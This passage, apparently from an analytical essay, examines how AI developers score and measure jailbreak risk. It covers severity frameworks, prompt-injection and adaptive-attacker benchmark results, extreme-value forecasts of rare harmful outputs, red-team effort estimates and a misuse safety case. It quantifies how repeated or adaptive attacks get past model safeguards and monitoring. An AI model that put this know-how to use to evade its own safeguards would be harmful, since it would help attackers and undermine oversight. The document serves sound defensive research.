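| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
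| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four components are close to Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one. The Forum groups the components under severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical.

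The Forum also gives capability gain more influence by using it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, whereas Anthropic's draft only stops the scoring when the gain is zero. Suppose one technique scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on everything else, and another scores 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else. A plain sum gives the first 10 and the second 3, although the second makes the model about as dangerous as if it had no safeguards. Tying the rating to capability gain should make such misrankings less common.

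The top score for capability gain also has a different meaning. A developer can test whether a jailbroken model performs like an unprotected one by running the same tasks on both, but Anthropic's top score requires someone to decide what counts as expert-level work, which is harder to check.

A jailbreak that scores zero under the Forum's framework may still be harmful, but ordinary measures such as platform policies and standard security ratings should deal with it. The Forum's example, according to Tom's Hardware, is help with flooding a website with traffic, which attackers can already buy on the black market. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

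### Problems with grading by uplift

Both scales come from the companies whose models they grade. Resilient Cyber compares this with software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer that an independent body, such as the security nonprofit OWASP, take over. Its author helped found OWASP's AI scoring project and so has a stake in the answer. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, although it agrees that Amazon's bypass was minor. The strongest evidence for that came from Anthropic's own comparison with other models. Only people with the full report could check that comparison, whereas anyone can check a published jailbreak.

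Uplift is also hard to measure, because evaluators need to know what an attacker could have done without the model. How to set that baseline "remains an open question", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

How much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). On that network, the models would give enormous uplift to a novice who only has to start the agent, but they might add little for an experienced team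 that could have got in anyway. AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker.

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak higher on capability gain if it is useful to experts and not only to novices. This makes sense if experts cause the worst damage, but there are many more novices, and a jailbreak that turned thousands of them into competent attackers could do a lot of harm without helping any experts.

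The baseline also depends on other companies' models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, the July announcement of tests on four flagship models, notes that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. If evaluators count poorly protected models among the available tools, a bypass of Fable 5 scores lower whenever a competitor with weak safeguards catches up in capability. That score would accurately measure what the bypass adds, but every developer could then excuse its own failures by pointing to the others. Each company could correctly claim that its model adds nothing, even while attackers become far more capable.

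Narrow jailbreaks can add up in a similar way. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, independently. He completes the attack 3.1% of the time. A jailbreak that raises his chance at one step to 90% raises this to 5.6%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Five such jailbreaks, one for each step, raise it to 59%, a gain of 56 points, although their separate gains total only 12.5. Anthropic allows evaluators to raise the level of a jailbreak that combines with others, but this only works for jailbreaks the developer knows about.

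AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* goes further and argues that limited, non-universal jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk domains. Its main example, the alleged bypass of Fable 5, is a poor one because the published evidence suggests the outputs gave attackers nothing new. The argument still holds for any narrow jailbreak that gives attackers a step they were missing.

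Finally, both scales rate a technique without regard to where people use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot, where a jailbreak could be an embarrassment, with a model that can act on a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could be a disaster. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that incidents should be judged by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. CVSS had the same weakness. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines, partly because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed.

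### Layers, monitoring and repair

People who accept that jailbreaks are inevitable usually rely on *defence in depth*, using several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Besides its classifiers, Anthropic lists as safeguards access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after a conversation has ended.

For three layers, the chance that an attack gets through is

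P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2 failed)

Three layers of defense that each miss 10% of attacks will together let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if the same attacks fool all three. An attacker will look for a disguise that fools every layer, so multiplying the average miss rates underestimates how many attacks will succeed. Safety training, classifiers and monitoring all work from the same conversation, so their failures are probably correlated. Identity checks don't depend on how someone phrases a request, so their failures should be more independent.

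Monitoring helps in another way, by limiting how long an attacker can keep trying. Let p be his chance of success on each attempt, and d the chance that the developer closes his account after a failed one. His chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and there is no monitoring, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting his account closed, his overall chance of success falls to 17%, and if that chance is 50%, it falls to 2%. With ten accounts, those figures rise to 84% and 18%, so monitoring works much better when new accounts are hard to get. These figures assume that nobody notices the successful attempt. A developer that detects it can still close the account and repair the weakness.

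The public evidence is strongest for blocking. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models with no universal jailbreaks came from the companies with the most developed layered defences. But the tests covered only the early layers, not what happens to an account over weeks of suspicious use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists classifiers and user monitoring among its members' methods and describes such measures as early-stage, with known limitations.

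There is less evidence that fast repair limits harm. Anthropic had a classifier against Amazon's technique ready within three weeks, but the model was off the market for nearly all of that time, so the episode doesn't show how much damage people could do before a repair reaches a live service. Developers also have to learn of a jailbreak before they can repair it. Anthropic now runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes arrangements for members to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. These channels make early repair more likely, but neither Anthropic nor the Forum has published how long jailbreaks typically stay usable, which would be the most direct test of the argument.

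Victims' defences are another layer of protection, and AISI's test doesn't establish how well they would work against the newest models. Its simulated network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. He also called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

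The defence-in-depth argument is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as a disaster. It is a weaker reason to believe that a particular jailbreak did no harm, because most of the evidence for that, such as account closures and misuse found by monitoring, is in the developers' private records.

### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can make a jailbreak harder to find by blocking more requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened its *safety margin*, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. This mostly affects people who aren't trying to get around the classifiers, so an average refusal rate is the right way to measure the effect, provided that the test prompts resemble their requests.

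Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people when malicious requests are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If a wider margin catches 99.9% of the malicious requests but doubles the false alarms, the classifier blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests to stop roughly one more malicious one. That may be worth it if the extra malicious request could lead to a serious attack, but the developer needs average rates like these to decide sensibly.

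Some benchmarks measure both harmful answers and over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes more than 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each with a matching harmless prompt. Models get a risk score and an over-refusal score. The pairing makes the comparison fairer because the harmless prompts cover the same sensitive subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that balances the two kinds of error and includes a test with common jailbreak techniques. A single index makes models easier to compare, but a bank that fears fraud and a hospital that needs answers about toxins would weigh the two errors differently, so they need separate scores.

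Harmless prompts have to come from the people the safeguards affect most. Resilient Cyber's author triggered Fable 5's classifier while looking up research on jailbreaks for his article, and the service switched him to Opus 4.8.

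## Can the worst case be estimated from ordinary test results?

Testers can learn something about how fast an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts by sending each of the prompts used to measure a refusal rate many times and keeping the results for each prompt separate. The refusal rate alone doesn't show this. Some researchers go further and extrapolate from a test of a thousand prompts to a service that receives millions.

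### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of its replies to a test list. If every request on the list has the same 1% chance and all attempts are independent, someone who sends his request k times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which is 63% for p = 0.01 and k = 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. Now suppose that one request in a hundred always gets harmful help and the other 99 never do. The average is still 1%, but a user who picks a request at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance, however long he goes on.

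Most models probably lie in between. If a mixture of easy and hard requests gets harmful help at an average rate of p per attempt, the share of requests that get it at least once in k independent attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% average and 100 attempts, that share could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and the average can't narrow the range. The model that fails on a single request isn't necessarily safer, because if the hundred requests are different ways of asking for the same thing, a user who tries them all is certain to succeed.

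*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with the chance that all k succeed. With 100 attempts per request, the all-succeed rate is 1% if one request in 100 always works and the others never do, but practically zero if every request has a 1% chance of working. Testers who report both figures can distinguish these two models even though their average success rates are the same. The all-succeed rate also indicates how useful a jailbreak would be to people who copy it from someone else.

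Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts per request, even if the model never gives harmful help. A success rate that rises with the number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of harmful help until people have checked the successes by hand.

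### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Developers publish such curves mostly for prompt injection. Two of the benchmarks come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Agent Red Teaming (ART) has 19 scenarios for planted instructions, and the newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark has 28. The table below gives the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within the stated number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 (ART) and Claude Opus 5 (IPI). The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the single-attempt rate and k is the number of attempts.

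| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt | More attempts | If every scenario were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ART | 0.1% | 9.6% after 100 | 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5, ART | 0.1% | 4.8% after 100 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
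| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100, so some scenarios must be much harder than the average. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both have a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% on ART, but after 100 attempts attackers succeed twice as often against Opus 4.8. Rounding may explain part of that difference, because a reported 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

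Both benchmarks use fixed pools of attacks that had worked on several models, so they have the same weakness as any stored list. They also become less useful over time. Anthropic stopped using ART as its main benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5 because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts, so an average across settings can misrepresent each one. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack failed all 200 times in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

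*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates from a small number of attempts to many. It gives each request its own unknown success probability and fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how those probabilities vary. For Opus 4.5, a beta curve that matches the results after 1 and 10 attempts predicts a success rate of about 85% after 100. This is closer to the measured 63% than the 99% estimate, but still far too high. A fit to two points is crude, and using results for each scenario would give a better one.

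The list of requests also affects the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tried each of 400 requests up to about 10,000 times and found that, contrary to earlier work, the success rate did not follow a fixed power law. The curve bent at high numbers of attempts. The bend depended on the hardest requests and was consistent with an effect of the list's limited size. An extrapolation from such a curve may reflect those few requests more than the model.

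### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic's cards also report tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. In coding environments it makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, Shade would have broken virtually all of them, but it broke 23 and failed all 200 attempts at each of the other 17. Against Opus 5 it succeeded on 0.56% of attempts and broke 13 scenarios.

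The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken at least once can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic found that this increase could be due to chance, since it came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

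Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection. But the coding test is lenient to the model in one respect, because Shade practised against earlier models and Anthropic then tried the resulting attacks on the new one. The results therefore measure how well attacks carry over to a new model, and an attacker who practised on that model directly might succeed more often.

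In a one-week bug bounty, expert red-teamers attacked several models without knowing which was which. Anthropic reports that 0.41% of their attempts in coding scenarios succeeded against Opus 4.8, about a seventeenth of Shade's rate. The bounty used different scenarios from Shade's, which may explain much of the gap. Its rules also lowered its success rate, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model but any number of failures.

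Browser tests show how a defender can learn to stop a fixed set of attacks. Attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in 25 with the existing ones. Anthropic then developed new safeguards, and the number fell to zero. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers had a chance to adapt their attacks to the new safeguards.

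### The most dangerous prompt in a larger sample

All these tests measure what happened with the number of prompts the testers used. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many.

They start with the probability h(x) that the model gives harmful help in reply to prompt x, which they call the *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test records only whether one reply was harmful. A prompt with h(x) = 0.001 and one with h(x) = 0.000000001 would both almost certainly get a refusal, but the first is a million times more likely to get harmful help. If testers know h(x) for each prompt, they can see how close the model came to failing even when none of its replies were harmful.

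Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest values of h. Let Q(n) be the value of h that only one prompt in n exceeds. The largest h in a sample of n prompts will be roughly Q(n), and will exceed it about 63% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, a tester can estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000), but not Q(1,000,000).

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The method has three steps:

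1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln h). This spreads out very small probabilities so that their differences are visible.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, find the share S of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The line should be straight near the top if the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, one of the three.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n for the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

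Substituting S = 1/n and solving gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᶜ

where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so c is positive. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is less than 1, and Q climbs towards certainty.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 1% start at a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of drawing a harmful response, while the most dangerous prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent is then 6 at 100 prompts and 4 at 1,000, so it falls to 2/3 of its value. It is forecast to do the same with every further tenfold increase, reaching 2.67 at 10,000 prompts, 1.78 at 100,000 and 1.19 at a million.

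| Number of prompts | Probability for the most dangerous prompt | Chance of at least one harmful reply if users send each prompt once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

The model would almost certainly have refused every prompt in the test, but it would still probably give harmful help to at least one of a million users. The last column comes from averaging h over the whole extrapolated distribution, which gives about 1.3 harmful replies per million prompts.

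If the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts has the forecast 1.7% chance of success per attempt, someone who happened on it and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. The researchers tested four Claude models, fitting the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and forecasting the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

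In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the harmful information, because sampling enough replies to measure a probability of one in a million would have taken far too much computation. Their method takes a single calculation per prompt, but it doesn't count other ways of saying the same thing.

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

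Underestimates are a safety concern because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a single bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring what an attacker would get. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, so a forecast of 30% might correspond to a true value of 13% or 47%. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted when the highest probability of a harmful reply would pass 50%. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to certify that a model is safe.

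The fit uses only ten values, so it can change a lot from one test set to another. The largest samples were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of prompts a day. They expect the line to hold at that scale, but nobody can check this directly. Even without an attacker, a rare kind of failure could make the line wrong. If one phrasing in 100,000 always works, as in the earlier example, a test of 1,000 phrasings will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest values among the others will not reflect it.

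### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Earlier research tried to estimate the average rather than the maximum. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate the probability that a small model produces a particular token on inputs from a known, artificial distribution, when that token is too rare for ordinary sampling.

One of their approaches is *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a distribution D′ in which the rare output is common, rather than from the real distribution D, and corrects for the difference by giving each hit (an input x that produces the output) the weight D(x)/D′(x). Suppose the output occurs once in a million inputs under D and once in ten under D′, and each hit has a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs from D′ would contain about 100 hits, so the estimate would be 100 × 0.00001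 / 1,000, which is the correct rate of one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of inputs to estimate this rate.

Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods using an error score where lower is better. In two sets of tests, a constant guess scored 6.5 and 6.9 on average, and the best method scored 2.2 and 3.2. A different method was best in each set. However, the estimates were only for single tokens and for inputs whose probabilities the researchers could calculate exactly. Nobody can do that calculation for the prompts that people type.

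Three papers from 2026 extend this work:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling on the replies to one prompt at a time. It steers the model towards harmful behaviour, samples replies from the steered version, and corrects for the steering. This avoids the formula problem, because a model assigns a probability to every reply it can give. It also removes the need for a fixed target sentence, the main shortcut in the method of Jones and colleagues, so developers could combine the two.
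- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each a step closer to the target. Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each multiply to one in a million, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. The paper also proposes a way to score estimators that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.
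- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, on the grounds that behaviour too rare to appear in development will appear once millions of people use a model.

These methods either make a tester's average more precise or measure h(x) for a prompt the tester already has. To find the worst case, a tester would also need the prompts that attackers will write.

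### When an attacker invents a new kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Their experiments satisfied this assumption by design, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instruction. The accuracy figures therefore show how well the method works for a larger number of similar prompts, but not for different kinds of prompts.

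In the worked example, the forecast for a million prompts was about 1.3 harmful replies, with a highest probability of 6.5% for any single prompt. Suppose an attacker discovers a new kind of prompt that works half the time, and 100 of the million prompts are of this kind. Those 100 would produce about 50 harmful replies. The forecast would be correct for the other 999,900 prompts but would miss nearly all the harm, because the ten prompts used to fit the line contained no information about the new kind.

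FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro give an idea of how large the error can be even without new techniques. Extrapolating from the random combinations would have predicted about 9 universal jailbreaks among another 500, but the red-teamer's 500 contained 231. This wasn't a test of extreme-value forecasting, but it violates the same assumption.

Extreme value theory describes the highest of many draws from one distribution. An attacker who learns from each reply also breaks that assumption during the attack. He drops the approaches that fail, so his hundredth prompt comes from a different distribution from his first. The developer also changes the conditions by patching weaknesses, which may make an old forecast too pessimistic.

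Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, and leave the question to later work. They used forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, a cheap one that could send many prompts and an expensive one that wrote better prompts. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100. But neither attacker learned from the model's replies. No published study seems to have made such a forecast and then compared it with what adaptive attackers achieved.

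An attacker can send random prompts of the kind used in the test. If the forecast is that these will probably succeed within 100,000 attempts, an attacker who can send that many should do at least as well. But a forecast that random prompts will fail puts no limit on what a better strategy could achieve.

Developers could also repeat the forecast on live traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability over time as a warning of how close a model is to failing, which would make changes in the users less of a problem. Whether this catches a new attack depends on how much traffic the developer measures. If 100 in a million prompts use the new attack, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A classifier that picks out suspicious prompts for measurement would improve those odds, unless the attacker designed the new prompts to look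 innocent.

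## What evidence can support a claim about attackers?

Statistical forecasts can't include prompts that attackers have yet to invent. A developer who wants to know what attackers can do has to let skilled people attack the model and record how many hours, attempts or dollars they need to get past its refusals, rather than how often it refuses. In the notation used earlier, testers are looking for the budget B at which M(B), the best attacker's chance of success, stops being small.

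### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK's AISI measures this effort with the cooperation of the companies. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that they found one in every system they had tested, but that the work was getting harder. On requests about biological misuse, one system took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a weakness that was already public. Another, released six months later, took about 40 times as long, more than 7 hours, and required a new attack.

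Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, adds two comparisons:

| What differs | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Subject, same model (other harms or biological misuse) | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Developer, latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming competition, AISI found that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The middle row of the table also explains why a developer can truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day people post harmful output from its model. That output probably concerns subjects with weaker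 safeguards.

Expert time is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies says. The 10-minute figure excludes the time someone else had spent discovering the weakness. The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of unnamed systems, and the latest models from different developers can differ by a factor of ten. If the two systems came from different companies, some of the rise reflects differences between the companies rather than change over the six months. But AISI's attackers were also improving, so the comparison may understate the later system's strength.

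The report covers systems released up to October 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool pays mostly for computing, so expert hours alone would understate how easily he could attack again. In June, AISI's red-teamers made slow progress on long cyber tasks with Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the effort needed to attack the best-protected systems is still rising, although that test covered a different subject and kind of task.

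Seven hours is still only one working day. It will stop people who are merely curious, but probably not an expert who has planned an attack for months. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. AISI argues that the cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so attackers will eventually get that capability elsewhere, but strong safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare.

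### No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours

When testers fail to find a universal jailbreak, developers usually report how long they tried. Those hours are a sample of the hours people could spend attacking the model, just as test prompts are a sample of possible requests. The sample is small compared with what a release can attract. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 drew an estimated 10,000 hours of attempts in a week, or about 1,400 a day. The bounty on the stand-in for Fable 5 totalled roughly 1,000 hours, less than the 2025 challenge drew in an average day.

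Suppose that every hour of attack has the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The table shows how likely a 1,000-hour test is to find none, and how long the public would need on average to find one at 1,400 hours a day:

| True rate of discovery | Chance that the test finds none | Average time until the public finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 333 hours | 5% | 6 hours |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | 17 hours |
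| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | 1 week |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 weeks |

A developer whose safeguards would last a week in public would therefore pass the test nine times out of ten. The daily figure could be too low, because a released model has far more users than a demo, or too high, because most of those users have no interest in breaking it and Anthropic had offered prizes. Counting only the 339 people who passed at least one level gives about 530 hours a day and makes the waiting times nearly three times as long.

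Hours of testing are also not equivalent. Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, whereas AISI's experts needed about 7 hours for the harder of the two systems they tested. The systems were different, so the ratio means little, but it is a good reason to ask who did the testing as well as how long it took.

The testers' access also affects how strong the evidence is. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with versions of the models that don't refuse, and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which OpenAI used to improve its safeguards. Few attackers have such access, so when testers who have it fail to break a model's safeguards, that is stronger evidence of resistance than a failure by the Fable 5 bounty's participants, who couldn't use the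 API.

Red-teamers need a reason to try hard. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn that red-teamers who own shares in the developer may not want to delay a release, and that others may get bored. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and dropping contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. They also recommend giving red-teamers at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have after the release.

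If testers attack a stand-in, the developer needs a separate argument that the released safeguards are at least as strong.

A model can withstand one set of attacks and still be jailbroken soon afterwards. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. By 3 August, AI Frontiers was reporting that somebody had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

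### A safety case based on effort

Even an accurate estimate of the effort an attack takes doesn't show whether that effort is enough, because that depends on how long attackers would persist and what they could do if they succeeded. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, from Redwood Research, AISI and other organisations, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that the model increases the expected harm each year by no more than a chosen amount, T.

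The argument has seven steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get these requests answered, in any order and any wording. A score from 0 to 1 tells them how useful each answer is compared with the unprotected model's. The developer records how many requests each person has got answered after each hour of work.
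3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test but learn when they would have lost them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the total time that a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage from a success (D), how long novices are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time.
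6. The developer calculates the expected harm with and without the protected model. The difference is the model's uplift.
7. The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below T. It then keeps testing, and if a forecast shows the uplift rising above T, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The expected harm in step 6 is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how novices' time budgets vary and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. (The paper's formula for the case without a model contains the unprotected model's p(t), which must be a misprint.) The link between the red-team results and the harm is

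p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time. A novice who uses the protected model has the same chance of success as one who uses the unprotected model, but reaches it later, by the time it takes to evade the safeguards.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that there are 100 attempts a year, and that novices give up after 1, 3 or 12 months:

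| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Success, no model | Success, unprotected model | Success, safeguards double the time | Success, safeguards quadruple the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

In this calculation, which doesn't use a refusal rate, the unprotected model adds 1.5 successes a year. Safeguards that double the time needed reduce this to 0.55, and safeguards that quadruple it reduce it to 0.1. If the developer had set T at 0.3 successes a year, it could release the model only with the stronger safeguards.

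A universal jailbreak that spread after the release would remove most of the added time, and the uplift would rise from 0.1 towards 1.5. The rise would be gradual because people would still need months to complete their projects. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative numbers of their own and found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so they accept a month as the time limit for repairs.

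### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They write that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The calculation's main advantage is that anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see how the result changes.

The estimates of how long novices would persist are probably the weakest part. They come from experts' judgement, because nobody can survey people who would spend a year planning mass harm, and the most persistent novices affect the result most. In the example, when safeguards double the time needed, about three-quarters of the remaining successes come from the tenth of novices who would spend a year. If that group were a fifth of all novices (and the least persistent group correspondingly smaller), the uplift would rise from 0.55 to 0.95.

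The number of attempts is similarly uncertain. The risk model holds it constant, but a tool that makes success more likely might persuade more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled after the release and safeguards doubled the time needed, the expected number of successes would be 1.3 instead of 0.65, and the uplift would be 1.2.

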